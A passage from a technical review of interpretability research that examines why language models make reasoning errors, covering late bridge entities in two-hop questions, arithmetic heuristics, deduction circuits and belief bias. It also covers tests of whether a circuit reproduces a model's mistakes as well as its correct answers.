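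3. Let the model continue from there.

This runs the layers in between a second time, now with the bridge available. The table shows where the bridge first appeared on average and how many errors back-patching could repair.

| Model | Layer of the bridge, right answers | Layer of the bridge, wrong answers | Errors repaired by patching the end of the first hop | Errors repaired by patching the end of the prompt |
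|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 8.9 | 9.1 | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 7.7 | 7.4 | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.9 | 11.9 | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 27.1 | 29.2 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 5.4 | 4.9 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 5.0 | 6.3 | 63% | 62% |

The repair rates are high, but Biran and colleagues counted a repair if any pair of layers produced the right answer. A model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs. If each pair had an independent 0.1% chance of producing the right answer by accident, at least one would succeed about 39% of the time. Real patches aren't independent, and a random disturbance will seldom produce a particular person's name, so accidents probably don't explain most of the repairs. Patching the same number of times from earlier layers into later ones would help estimate how many they explain.

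The evidence that the bridge was late is weaker than the evidence that patching helps. The bridge appeared later in wrong answers than in correct ones for only four of the six models, and for Llama 2 7B the average difference was just 0.2 layers. The averages leave out every case in which Patchscopes never detected the bridge, which was more than half of the wrong answers for three of the models. Patching may have fixed some answers simply because it gave the model more computation.

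### When the intermediate answer wins

In *Back Attention*, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) found that a model often gives the bridge as its answer. They tested Llama 2 7B on 568 questions about people, such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is", and compared the model's scores for three names for each question. In this example, the names were Leopold, the right answer; Maria, Mozart's mother and the bridge; and Constanze, Mozart's own wife. The right answer ranked first in 52.3% of cases, the bridge in 42.4% and the remaining name in 5.3%. The bridge therefore accounted for nearly nine in ten errors, although the comparison would miss any wrong answer outside the three names.

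Their explanation is that the model processes "mother" without access to the words that follow, so its activations there are the same as for "Mozart's mother is", and the upper layers are preparing to output "Maria". In the wrong answers, the end of the prompt drew heavily on those upper-layer activations at about layer 28 of 32. The few remaining layers raised the score for "Maria" more than the score for "Leopold". For example, if the two started with equal logits and these layers added 3 to "Leopold" and 4 to "Maria", "Maria" would end up about 2.7 times as probable.

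Yu and colleagues say this only partly agrees with *Hopping Too Late*. They agree that the model retrieves the bridge late, but say it still uses some of its knowledge about the bridge and fails because the intermediate answer competes with the final one. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites both studies as evidence that models often retrieve the bridge correctly but don't use it in their higher layers.

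To let the model use the bridge earlier, Yu and colleagues added a component that they call back attention:

B = softmax( h_s W_q (h_t W_k)ᵀ / √d ) h_t W_v W_o

Unlike in ordinary attention, where all the activations come from the same layer, h_s comes from a lower layer and h_t from higher ones. The W matrices are learned weights and d is a scaling constant. The model runs once, then runs again with B added to the lower layer's activations. Attaching this component to layer 6 of Llama 3 8B and training it raised accuracy on two-hop questions from 11.5% to 47.8%. Three other models improved by similar amounts. In the Mozart example, the component carried information from layers 27–30 at "mother" down to layer 6 at the end of the prompt, as the explanation predicts.

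Training on the task might have improved accuracy even without back attention, and the published comparison is with models that had no such training. An arithmetic experiment gives better evidence that the location of back attention matters. Adding a back attention component to layer 6 of the original Llama 7B raised accuracy on sums of three numbers from 67.1% to 93.2%, and the benefit declined steadily as the component moved to higher layers.

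### When the bridge is wrong rather than late

In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) tested when the bridge entity has to be available. Shi recorded a model's representation of an entity in the neutral sentence "This is about [name]" and inserted it into two-hop questions at different layers. Inserting it somewhere in layers 2 to 10 of Qwen2.5-7B, or 6 to 12 of Qwen3-8B, raised accuracy from 3–6% to 20–26%, nearly as high as the 22–34% from naming the entity in the question. Inserting it in late layers failed. This supports the idea of a deadline more directly than back-patching does, because Shi inserted the same information and changed only the layer.

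But a model can still answer wrongly when it has the bridge (the answer to the first hop) in time for the second hop. On another set of questions, three models completed only 57% to 68% of the second hops when Shi supplied a suitable representation of the bridge, compared with 43% to 51% of comparable questions when they relied on their own recall.

Most of Shi's paper is about facts that a model learns through additional training. After learning that someone is now a citizen of Japan, a model can repeat this almost every time. But when asked for the head of state of that person's country, it often names the head of state of the old country, or answers "Japan". Accuracy on such questions was about 30% in all three models. In Qwen2.5-7B, the activations at the words describing the country were still closer to the old country than to the new one in 62% of cases. In those cases, the model had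 therefore found a bridge (the intermediate answer) early enough to use it in the next step, but it had found the wrong country.

Replacing only those activations with the representation of the new country raised accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B from 21–28% to 54–55%. Inserting the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20% in any of the models, so the improvement depended on the content of the patch. Shi then added a term to the training that penalises the difference between the model's activations h at the description and its normal representation e of the new entity:

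L_read = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

This raised accuracy to between 62% and 71%. A model that can state each fact separately can still fail a two-hop question because it identifies the bridge entity too late or identifies the wrong one. Telling these two causes apart requires looking at the activations.

### Longer chains of facts

Questions that combine more facts don't fit a simple sequence of hops. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B on questions that require up to four facts. Among the questions each model got wrong, GPT-J could state all the separate facts in 34% of cases, and Llama 3, the stronger model, in 58%. Missing knowledge could therefore explain fewer than half of Llama 3's errors.

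If a model resolved the facts in order, each bridge would appear before the final answer. This was broadly true for two-hop questions. But when Llama 3 correctly answered four-hop questions, the final answer could be decoded at the end of the prompt from layer 4.2 on average, while the first bridge could be decoded at the subject's name only from layer 5.6. Liu and colleagues propose that a model uses the whole prompt to recall many possible entities at once, and that deeper attention layers then select the answer. If so, a late bridge would matter less.

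Liu and colleagues then examined the errors that models made despite answering the single-fact questions correctly. Entities from later hops were harder to decode in the early layers, and the final answer often did not become dominant in the deeper ones. They call these failures of recall and extraction. The second finding adds little, because the model would probably have given the right answer if it had become dominant. Their causal experiments used only questions that the models answered correctly, so their account of the errors is based on observation.

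Writing out the bridge avoids the problem of resolving it too late, because once the model has written "John Lennon", the name passes through every layer again, starting from the first. Biran and colleagues say that methods such as chain-of-thought prompting would be far more effective than back-patching if the only goal were to answer such questions correctly. In their survey of reasoning models, Hu and colleagues report that these models use about as many of their layers as their base models do, and attribute the models' improvement to longer contexts rather than deeper computation for each token. Late resolution is therefore most likely to cause an error in a chain of thought when a single step combines several facts without writing out the intermediate results.

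### Arithmetic with many small rules

A written calculation can also go wrong within a single token. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2025), Nikankin, Reusch, Mueller and Belinkov studied how models such as Llama 3 8B answer short sums. They used activation patching to find the circuit involved, then examined individual neurons in its MLP layers.

"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" reports that when the language models it studied did arithmetic, many neurons each recognised a simple pattern, such as a result within a certain range, and raised the logits of the numbers that fit. The right answer usually got the highest logit because it fitted more of the active patterns than any other number. The study found no general procedure like the one children learn at school. It calls the mechanism it did find a "bag of heuristics".

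The correct answer to 226 − 68 is 158. Suppose one group of neurons adds 3 to the logit of every number from 150 to 159, and another adds 3 to the logit of every number that ends in 8. Then 158 gets 6, while 148 and 151 get 3 each. If the first group adds only 1, and other neurons wrongly add 2 to the numbers from 140 to 149, then 148 gets 5 and 158 gets 4. The model would write 148, which has the right last digit but is too low by ten.

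Nikankin and colleagues found that when a model got a sum wrong, its heuristic neurons tended to give the right answer too little support. As with the extraction failures in longer chains of facts, this partly restates that the model gave another answer. It is more informative here because the neurons respond to identifiable patterns, so researchers can check which one failed to respond. Nikankin and colleagues also disabled the neurons whose patterns fitted a given sum, which reduced accuracy more than disabling others did. This shows that the neurons matter, but it doesn't establish that they caused the model's ordinary mistakes.

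A bag of heuristics might also have caused the wrong digit in the twentieth power of 1.0175 that Tan and colleagues couldn't explain. However, the evidence for this account comes from single operations on short numbers, which are much simpler than that calculation.

### Why a wrong sum passes the check

A model can notice that it has written a wrong sum, but small models often don't. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf, Plank and Bernardi, EMNLP 2025) investigates why by tracing the circuits that four small language models use to judge whether given solutions to simple arithmetic problems are correct.

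All four models relied heavily on attention heads called consistency heads, which check whether the numbers in a solution agree. In "5 + 8 = 14, so she has 13 apples," the two results differ, so the heads can detect a problem. In "5 + 8 = 14, so she has 14 apples," the numbers agree and the model tends to accept the solution, although the sum is wrong.

The models could often do the calculation themselves, so the failure wasn't simply a lack of arithmetic. Bertolazzi and colleagues found that the models did their checking mainly in the middle layers, while the result of the calculation became fully available only in higher ones. By the time the model had computed 13, it had already done most of its checking. As with the late bridge in two-hop questions, the network produces the information after the layers that would use it.

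The study directly examined failures to detect errors that the researchers had put into the solutions. It therefore helps to explain why a model misses a wrong step, but not why it writes one. It also doesn't show that larger reasoning models have the same weakness. Those models can write out a second calculation before they judge the first, and von Recum and colleagues found that such models usually recovered from inserted errors.

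### Circuits for correct deductions

Research on logical reasoning has mostly started from problems that models solve. In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2025), Kim, Valentino and Freitas studied syllogisms. Given "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", a model should continue with C. The middle term, B, links the premises but must not appear in the conclusion. In a version of GPT-2, the researchers found a circuit that suppresses B, leaving C as the more probable answer. They found similar patterns in other model families.

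The circuit was necessary and sufficient for the forms of syllogism on which the models scored at least 60%. This restriction suits a study of correct reasoning, but it leaves out the forms the models get wrong most often. If suppression of the middle term were too weak, the model would probably give that term as its answer, much as Llama 2 answers "Maria" instead of "Leopold". Testing this would require tracing the circuit on wrong answers.

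In *A Implies B*, Hong and colleagues analysed how Mistral-7B and the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 handle small problems in propositional logic. The three models had similar but not identical circuits, containing attention heads with four roles: finding the relevant rule, moving information about it, processing the facts, and choosing the answer. This work also explains how the models reach correct answers.

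*Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) extended this approach to chains of thought with several inferences. The problems consist of facts and rules about single letters. For example, if F and K are true and there is a rule that F and K imply E, the model can add E to its list of known facts. Worked examples in the prompt show the model how to write each inference in a compact notation that gives the premises, the rule and the new fact.

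When tested on correct solutions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4 gave some tokens a probability below 80%. Most of these tokens occurred where the model had to choose a premise, decide whether to add another, or choose a rule. The models were usually confident about punctuation and, once the premises and rule were in place, about the new fact. This suggests that a step is most likely to go wrong when the model chooses what to combine.

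To find the attention heads behind these choices, Nguyen and colleagues made pairs of prompts that differed in a fact, a rule or the method shown in the examples, so that each prompt required a different token. They copied one head's activations from the original prompt into the altered one and measured the average effect:

AIE = average of [ P(t | altered prompt with the head's original activations) − P(t | altered prompt) ]

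A head's effect is the average increase, in percentage points, in the probability of the original prompt's correct token when that head is copied. One head in the Llama model had an effect of more than 30 points on the choice of rule, while the highest effects in the Qwen models were above 12 points. Heads that read facts and rules were mostly in earlier layers than those that made the choices.

Before any intervention, about 50% of the Llama model's inference steps were correct, and about 65% of Qwen3-8B's. Disabling roughly 3% of the heads, chosen for their measured effects, reduced step accuracy to nearly zero in all four models. Phi-4's answers became no better than guesses, with 44.6% correct on ProntoQA, which has two possible answers, and 29.2% on ProofWriter, which has three. Disabling 3% of the heads at random did far less damage. Disabling the chosen heads also lowered scores on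 MMLU exam questions more than random removal did, so these heads aren't used only for deduction.

These results are strong evidence that correct steps depend on the heads, but they don't show that failures in the same heads caused the half of the Llama model's steps that were wrong. The altered prompts don't contain reasoning errors either, because altering each prompt also changed its correct answer. To connect the heads to a real error, Nguyen and colleagues could take a wrong step, replace one head's activations with those from a similar problem that the model solved, and see whether the step becomes correct.

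Their main dataset also excludes problems like the one about Ana and Dee, because they removed every question that the facts and rules could not settle. A head that selects the best available rule might work well on the remaining questions and still be harmful when no rule applies. Step 2 in that example failed in this way, because the model drew a conclusion when it should have drawn none.

### When a believable conclusion wins

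Belief bias is the tendency to accept an argument as valid because its conclusion is believable. An example is accepting the argument "All dogs are animals. All poodles are animals. Therefore, all poodles are dogs." The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises. With "cats" in place of "poodles", both premises are still true but the conclusion is false.

*Language Models Show Human-Like Content Effects on Reasoning* (Dasgupta et al., 2022) showed that large language models made this kind of mistake in patterns similar to people's. The attestation bias that McKenna and colleagues identified is closely related. Both findings describe behaviour, so they don't reveal which computation lets the belief interfere with the inference.

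Kim and colleagues found a candidate mechanism in their study of syllogisms. When they replaced the letters in them with meaningful words, additional attention heads that carry commonsense knowledge became involved alongside the formal circuit. They describe this as partial "contamination" of the reasoning mechanism. On this account, a model has a procedure for combining the premises, but the output of that procedure competes with an answer that the model's world knowledge makes probable.

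This is one of the few proposed mechanisms for faulty inferences made when the model has every premise it needs. However, finding that extra heads take part doesn't show how many wrong answers they cause. A stronger test would be to disable them on arguments such as the one about poodles. If the model then rejected more invalid arguments but still accepted the valid ones, the heads would be a likely cause of the bias. Belief bias can't explain every error of this type. The model had no prior beliefs about Ana's and Dee's ages, so something else must have produced the false ranking in step 2.

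### Is there a layer at which the error becomes unavoidable?

Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025) propose a much more general explanation in *Distributional Semantics Tracing*. They argue that a hallucination develops gradually across layers until a "commitment layer", after which it is inevitable. In one of their examples, the speaker sees a bass at a concert and asks whether it is a fish. OLMo 2 answers yes because the strong association between "bass" and fish outweighs the musical context.

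Their method combines several existing techniques, including Patchscopes, to draw a network of concepts for each layer. Some paths through the network follow the context and others follow misleading associations. A score called Distributional Semantics Strength, or DSS, compares them:

DSS = total strength of the correct contextual paths / total strength of all active paths

If the path from "concert" to the instrument had a strength of 2, and the path from "bass" to fish a strength of 6, the score would be 2/(2 + 6), or 0.25. The researchers place the commitment layer where the correct path has collapsed and the strength of the wrong one has stabilised. In an example about the word "bank", a Qwen3 model began to drift towards the financial meaning at layer 15 and reached the commitment layer at layer 28. If this was the 0.6-billion-parameter version used in their tests, which has 28 layers,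 the supposed point of no return was the end of the network, after which no answer can change anyway.

Bhatia and colleagues report a correlation of −0.863 between a model's average DSS and its rate of hallucination. This is less impressive than it looks, because calculating DSS requires knowing which interpretation is correct. They also calculate it from the last layer, just before the model chooses its next token. A low score there means that the wrong interpretation is already stronger, so we would expect more wrong answers.

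The method also scored higher than ten alternatives on the researchers' measure of faithfulness. It averaged 0.71 on four small models, compared with 0.62 for the best alternative, and scored 0.79 on Gemma 2 9B. But the measure depends partly on whether the explanation's logic leads to the correct conclusion. A faithful explanation of a wrong answer should lead to the wrong answer, so an explanation could score higher by leaving out the error.

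The tests covered Racing Thoughts, a benchmark of errors in interpreting words in context, and five areas of HALoGEN, a hallucination benchmark: imported code packages, biographies, questions with false assumptions, claims about US senators, and scientific references. The results support the idea that familiar associations compete with context, which is most relevant to misread words and misremembered facts. Because none of the tests covered arithmetic or formal deduction, the results provide no direct evidence about a step like the one that misplaced Dee.

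Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't causally isolated the two kinds of path, and they call their account a testable hypothesis. To show that a layer is a point of no return, they would have to insert the correct information before and after it and find that only the earlier insertion changes the answer. Shi's experiment with bridge entities comes close to this test, but it showed how late the model can use one piece of information, not that hallucinations in general become unavoidable at a particular layer. Even if such a layer exists, it would determine only the next token, and a model that writes a chain of thought can still correct itself in the following sentence.

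## How can an explanation of an error be tested?

Experiments can test an explanation of an error. For example, if certain attention heads caused a wrong step, removing them should prevent it. But most tests of circuits use tasks that the model usually gets right, and a circuit can pass them without accounting for the model's mistakes. On a simple name-identification task, circuits that matched at least 97% of GPT-2's correct choices reproduced only 11% to 42% of its errors in the main comparison.

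### Five tests of one explanation

Suppose researchers want to explain step 2 of the solution about Ana and Dee, "Dee is older than Cal, so Dee comes between Ben and Cal." They propose that a small group of attention heads builds a single ranking and inserts X directly above Y whenever a premise has the form "X is older than Y". The premise about Dee comes last, so Dee ends up just above Cal and below Ben.

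| Test | What the researchers do | Result that supports the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Replace the heads' outputs with averages from other prompts | Step 2 disappears |
| Sufficiency | Keep the heads and replace the activations of the rest of the network | The false ranking still appears |
| Repair | Change the heads' activations during the original run | The model leaves Dee's place open and answers "cannot tell" |
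| Prediction | Forecast the model's answers to new problems before running it | Errors occur where the researchers expected them, and not elsewhere |
| Error reproduction | Run the proposed mechanism alone on many problems | It gives the same wrong answers as the full model, as well as the same right ones |

The same logic applies to text. Resampling a written step and masking a word in the prompt are both removal tests.

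Prediction is the easiest test to run because it needs only the model's answers. For example, a prompt might say that Eva is taller than Finn, Finn is taller than Gus, and Hal is taller than Gus. If the explanation is right, the model should place Hal between Finn and Gus, but should place Finn between Hal and Gus when the premise about Hal comes first.

A successful forecast can fit several explanations. If the model had learned a habit from puzzles with complete rankings, we would also expect an error on the first prompt, although we would have less reason to expect a different ranking on the second. Neither forecast would show that the proposed heads caused the error, so the network's internals have to be tested as well.

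### When removal misleads

Disabling heads that carry people's names would probably stop the model from writing step 2, but it would also stop the model from writing anything sensible about Dee. Researchers therefore need to check that the model can still answer other questions about the premises, and that disabling the same number of random heads has less effect. *MechRL* (2026), which presents an automated way of finding circuits, checks its results in three ways. The circuit should contain the components that people had already identified for the task, removing the circuit should destroy the behaviour, and a random circuit of the same size should not produce the behaviour.

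Removal can also miss a real cause if the network has a second route to the same answer, much as removing one of two duplicate passages may change nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example in which two internal nodes, A and B, each copy the input X, and the output is:

Y = A or B

If X is 1, either node can produce the output without the other. Comparing only the circuit's output with the network's can't distinguish between A and B, and preferring the smaller circuit doesn't help because the two circuits are the same size. In this case, researchers can tell them apart by also comparing how the circuit and the network respond to changes in single nodes.

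Something similar happens in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied a task called indirect object identification, in which the model should continue "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to" with "Sara". They found three connections that were enough to get 86.7% of such prompts right with every other connection removed. But removing any one of the three from the full model left its accuracy at 99.8% or higher, so a researcher who tested them one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered. Removing any two reduced accuracy to about 31%.

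### A repair that misses the cause

Suppose that when the model is about to answer the question about Ana and Dee, "yes" has a logit of 4 and "cannot tell" has a logit of 2. Adding 3 to the logit of "cannot tell" makes it about 2.7 times as probable as "yes". The answer is now correct, but the same change would have corrected it whether the error came from the order of the premises, the training data or anything else. The change might also make the model answer "cannot tell" when asked whether Ana is older than Cal, which the premises do settle.

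*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) reports a more careful push of this kind, on questions that models answered wrongly. Raising the internal support for the right answer to the level typical of successful answers corrected the first token in 83.0% to 92.2% of failures. A random change of the same size corrected at most 0.6%, so not just any disturbance would have worked. But the researchers aimed the push at the right answer, so its success shows that more support would have been enough, but it doesn't explain why the support was missing.

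*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) shows that AI agents can repair a system without correctly diagnosing its fault. The agents had to restore faulty simulated gene networks to a healthy state and identify the fault. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each restored all 20 networks of medium difficulty, but Opus correctly diagnosed only 55% of them and Sonnet only 35%. An agent could often compensate for a fault by changing a gene further down the chain. Similarly, changing a late layer of a language model could cancel an error that began much earlier.

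Counting only the corrected answers can also hide damage. In *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, Li and Li (2026) changed the activations of several small models that had to decide whether to call a tool, ask for clarification, answer directly or decline. For Phi-3.5-mini, the change produced a net gain of 55 correct decisions. But it broke 52 of the 93 correct decisions it touched, so it must have corrected 107 wrong ones. Pushing the activations in a random direction, or in the opposite direction, still gave a net gain of 14, so some of the improvement didn't depend on finding the right direction.

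A repair is much better evidence for an explanation when similar changes elsewhere fail. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a language model analysed a damaged copy of a model and attributed the damage to one parameter matrix. Its repair changed that matrix and 19 others. On 200 new problems, the change to the first matrix alone restored accuracy almost to the original level, while the changes to the other 19 left the copy broken. The earlier arithmetic repair, in which switching off a multiplication feature corrected a sum, had no such comparison.

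### Does the circuit make the same mistakes?

A circuit that answers correctly where the full model fails can't explain the failure. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, turned this observation into a test. They run the full model on a set of prompts and divide the prompts according to whether its answer is right. Then they run the circuit, with replacement values for everything outside it, and calculate three numbers:

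A_ok = share of the model's correct answers that the circuit also gives

A_err = share of the model's wrong answers that the circuit also gives

Δ = A_ok − A_err

The circuit must give the same wrong answer as the model to count towards A_err. If the model answers "yes" to the question about Ana and Dee, a circuit that answers "no" is also wrong but doesn't reproduce the error.

Their main task was name identification, with two possible answers for each prompt. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 test prompts. The researchers tested a well-known circuit of 26 attention heads that people had worked out by hand, and circuits found by three automated methods (ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning). The table gives the results when average activations replace those outside each circuit.

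| Circuit | Usual faithfulness score | Agreement on correct answers | Agreement on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC, 402 connections | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 connections | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning, 256–268 connections | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The answer can only be one of two names, so a circuit that failed to reproduce an error gave the right answer. The manual circuit therefore answered correctly on almost 85% of the prompts that GPT-2 got wrong. The EAP-IG circuit was best at reproducing errors, but it kept about a fifth of the network's connections, far more than the other automated circuits.

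The usual score misses this because it is an average:

F = (m̄_C − m̄_∅) / (m̄_M − m̄_∅)

Here m̄ is the average margin, meaning the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. C is the circuit, M the full model and ∅ an empty circuit. A score of 1 means that the circuit's average margin equals the model's. Suppose the model has a margin of 4 on 99 prompts and −1 on the one prompt it gets wrong, for an average of 3.95. A circuit with a margin of 4 on the same 99 prompts and +1 on the last has an average of 3.97. If the empty circuit's average is 0, the score F is about 1.005, which is almost perfect even though the circuit does not reproduce the model's only error.

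Overall agreement with GPT-2 would be just as uninformative here, because a rule that always chose the right name would match it on 99.1% of prompts but reproduce none of its errors.

All three automated methods tried to match the model's full output distribution, including on prompts that it got wrong, so this result is more surprising than if they had searched for circuits that solve the task. Part of the problem is that errors are rare and so have little influence on the search. When the researchers gave errors half of the total weight in the search, ACDC's agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but its agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. At GPT-2's usual error rate, the resulting circuit would match about 245 more errors per 100,000 prompts but about 7,600 fewer correct answers.

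In another test, Gemma 2 2B answered multiple-choice science questions. Errors were common, with wrong answers to 38.4% of the questions used to find the circuit. A circuit with 1% of the connections still matched only 54.4% of the model's errors on the test questions, compared with 80.3% of its correct answers.

### When the gap is small or disappears

Not every circuit has this weakness. Zhang and colleagues also tested a four-layer model that completes Python function documentation by choosing the next argument from 14 candidates. The model was wrong on about 35% of the prompts. A circuit of 500 connections found with EAP-IG reproduced 69.4% of its errors and 65.6% of its correct answers. Guessing would match about 7% of either, so the circuit captured much of what leads the model to its particular wrong answers, though it missed about a third of the model's choices.

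However, a small gap can result from low agreement on correct answers. For the manual circuit on this task, the gap shrank from 41.3 to 8.2 percentage points when activations from other prompts replaced the averages, mainly because agreement on correct answers fell from 77.1% to 47.2%. The gap therefore has to be reported with the two agreement rates used to calculate it.

Differences in the model's confidence also explain some of the gaps. Models often make errors when two answers have nearly equal logits, and even a slightly inaccurate circuit can reverse such a close choice. Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a correct answer on which the model had a similar margin between its top two candidates. In one comparison, on difficult science questions, a circuit for Llama 3.1 8B matched 80.0% of all correct answers and 54.9% of errors, but only 46.7% of the paired correct answers. On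 those questions, the circuit was worse at reproducing close decisions, whether the model got them right or wrong.

Close decisions don't account for the whole result on names. After the pairing, which covered 805 of the 884 errors, the manual circuit's gap fell only from 84.3 to 80.1 points, while EAP-IG's fell from 57.4 to 39.5. All twelve combinations of circuit and replacement method on the name task still matched correct answers better than errors.

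### Restoring the missing heads

If a circuit misses errors because it leaves out the parts that cause them, restoring those parts should bring the errors back. Zhang and colleagues tested this with the manual circuit for the name task:

1. They listed 3,574 possible additions, each consisting of one attention head at one position in the prompt.
2. They searched for additions that made the circuit reproduce more errors, with penalties for making it larger and for losing more than half a point of agreement on correct answers.
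3. They removed additions that turned out to be unnecessary, which left 63.
4. They fixed this circuit and tested it on 26,000 prompts that they had not used in the search.

GPT-2 made 225 errors on the new prompts. The original circuit reproduced 14.2% of them, and the extended circuit reproduced 75.1%, an increase of 137 errors. Agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.34% to 98.93%, but that drop amounts to 106 answers.

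Two controls make this result more convincing. In the first, random extensions with a matching structure reproduced between 17.3% and 41.3% of the errors, with a median of 29.3%. Adding heads at random therefore helps, but far less than adding the selected ones. In the second, the researchers gave the original circuit a constant bias towards the repeated name, which is the wrong answer in this task. They set the bias so that this circuit lost about as much agreement on correct answers as the extended one. The biased circuit reproduced only 20.4% of the errors, so the extended circuit wasn't simply choosing the wrong name more often.

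The researchers then tested how the restored heads led to the wrong name. The original circuit contains heads that discourage the model from copying the repeated name, and the added heads changed their signal. Copying the changed signal into the original circuit was enough to make it choose the wrong name on 120 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. Part of the change came from the object in the sentence. When the researchers replaced the information that the added heads took from a word such as "bone" with information from "snack", 107 of the 137 answers became correct. When they held the discouraging signal fixed during this replacement, 68 of the 107 corrections disappeared.

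This one explanation passed a sufficiency test, a repair test and error reproduction on new prompts, but it is still incomplete. The extended circuit missed about a quarter of the errors, and the researchers traced only those it had newly reproduced. They also don't know which properties of the object matter. On another 5,200 prompts, the extended circuit lost 0.85 points of agreement on correct answers, more than the half-point limit used in the search. The comparison with random extensions is also somewhat biased towards the selected heads, because only they came from a search that rewarded error reproduction.

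Zhang and colleagues call error reproduction a necessary but insufficient test. A circuit could produce the same wrong answers as the model through a different process. On one set of science questions, adding a fitted bias for each answer letter raised agreement on errors from 38.5% to 62.8%, although such a correction doesn't explain how the model reasons.

All of these tasks require choosing one token from a short list, and none involves a chain of thought. To apply the test to step 2, researchers would have to decide which wordings count as the same error, since "Dee comes between Ben and Cal" and "Dee is just above Cal" express the same false ranking. They would also have to decide whether to give the circuit the model's earlier steps or have it generate its own.

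### Several circuits for one behaviour

Passing these tests is weaker evidence for an explanation if other explanations pass them too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for competing explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The researchers found 85 circuits in it that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. On average, each circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations in terms of logical operations such as "and" and "or".

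Larger networks had more possible explanations, while networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer, at least up to four tasks. So it is hard to tell from these toy networks how many explanations a language model would have.

Chen and colleagues found the same kind of ambiguity in GPT-2 small. They searched for one circuit that solved the name task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared 96, or 4.1% of all the connections found in either. Each scored 100% when it ran alone, and removing either one from the full model reduced accuracy to about 46%, so both passed the sufficiency and removal tests. The shared connections may explain this, because removing either circuit also removes them.

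This result counts against the hope *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) expressed, that a circuit that matches the model and includes everything relevant should be relatively unique. However, the full model also scored 100.0% on Chen and colleagues' prompts, so there were practically no errors on which the two circuits could differ.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked what two competent analysts might conclude from the same model. He searched for circuits for the name task under 15,840 combinations of settings from published methods, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about its size and the layers it mainly used. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, from 41.1% of the circuits, attributed the behaviour to the early layers, and the next most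 common, from 28.5%, attributed it to the late layers.

The headline figure makes the disagreement look larger than it is. About a third of the circuits had only ten connections, and the smallest circuits were hardly more accurate than guessing, which means many of them weren't good explanations. When Mahale left size out of the statements and compared only circuits of the same size, the disagreement rate fell to 27.1%. His study also covers only one model and one task, and he is its sole author.

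In his data, the circuits' mistakes hardly coincided, even at sizes where accuracy was high. Two circuits that were each right 95% of the time and made unrelated mistakes would agree on 90.5% of prompts. The circuits in the most accurate group agreed on about 92%. If the circuits make different mistakes, most of them can't be making the same mistakes as the model. Testing whether a circuit reproduces the model's errors could therefore rule out many circuits that look equally good on correct answers.

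*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reaches the more reassuring conclusion that different circuits found for the same task are samples of the same computation. The researchers extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, all for a task in which the model has to copy a token from earlier in the prompt. The circuits had different connections depending on whether the prompts used common or rare tokens, but connections found with one kind of prompt also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. Activations from one kind of prompt could also replace those from another.

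Both findings may be right, because the studies used different tasks and ways of choosing circuits. Chen and colleagues searched for circuits with little overlap, while Makou and colleagues ran an ordinary search on varied prompts. To find out whether two circuits with different connections are one mechanism or two, researchers have to compare what the circuits do on the same inputs.

A higher score doesn't necessarily identify the better circuit either. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, compared pairs of equally sized circuits from four automated methods. On four language-model tasks, the circuit that scored higher on the usual type of measure matched the model's answers less often than the other circuit in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. The difference was small in most of these cases, averaging only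 one or two percentage points. Larger differences occurred when the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with zeros.

Geng and colleagues attribute the wrong rankings to the replacement values. Isolating a circuit changes the inputs its components receive, so a high score may mean only that the circuit works well with those artificial inputs. They selected 100 wrongly ranked pairs and restored some of the original activations around the circuits, which corrected the ranking in 96. They tried up to 50 restorations per pair, so some of the corrections may be due to chance, although each one also had to work on new prompts. Their measure of which circuit is better has the same problem, because it also comes from running the circuit with activations taken from other prompts.

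Méloux and colleagues point out that having several valid explanations may not matter if the aim is to predict or control a model. It matters more for a diagnosis. If the error in step 2 could be explained either by early heads that encode the order of the premises incorrectly or by late heads that bias the output toward complete rankings, the two explanations would imply different repairs and different predictions about new problems.

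### Do explanations help people predict or fix errors?

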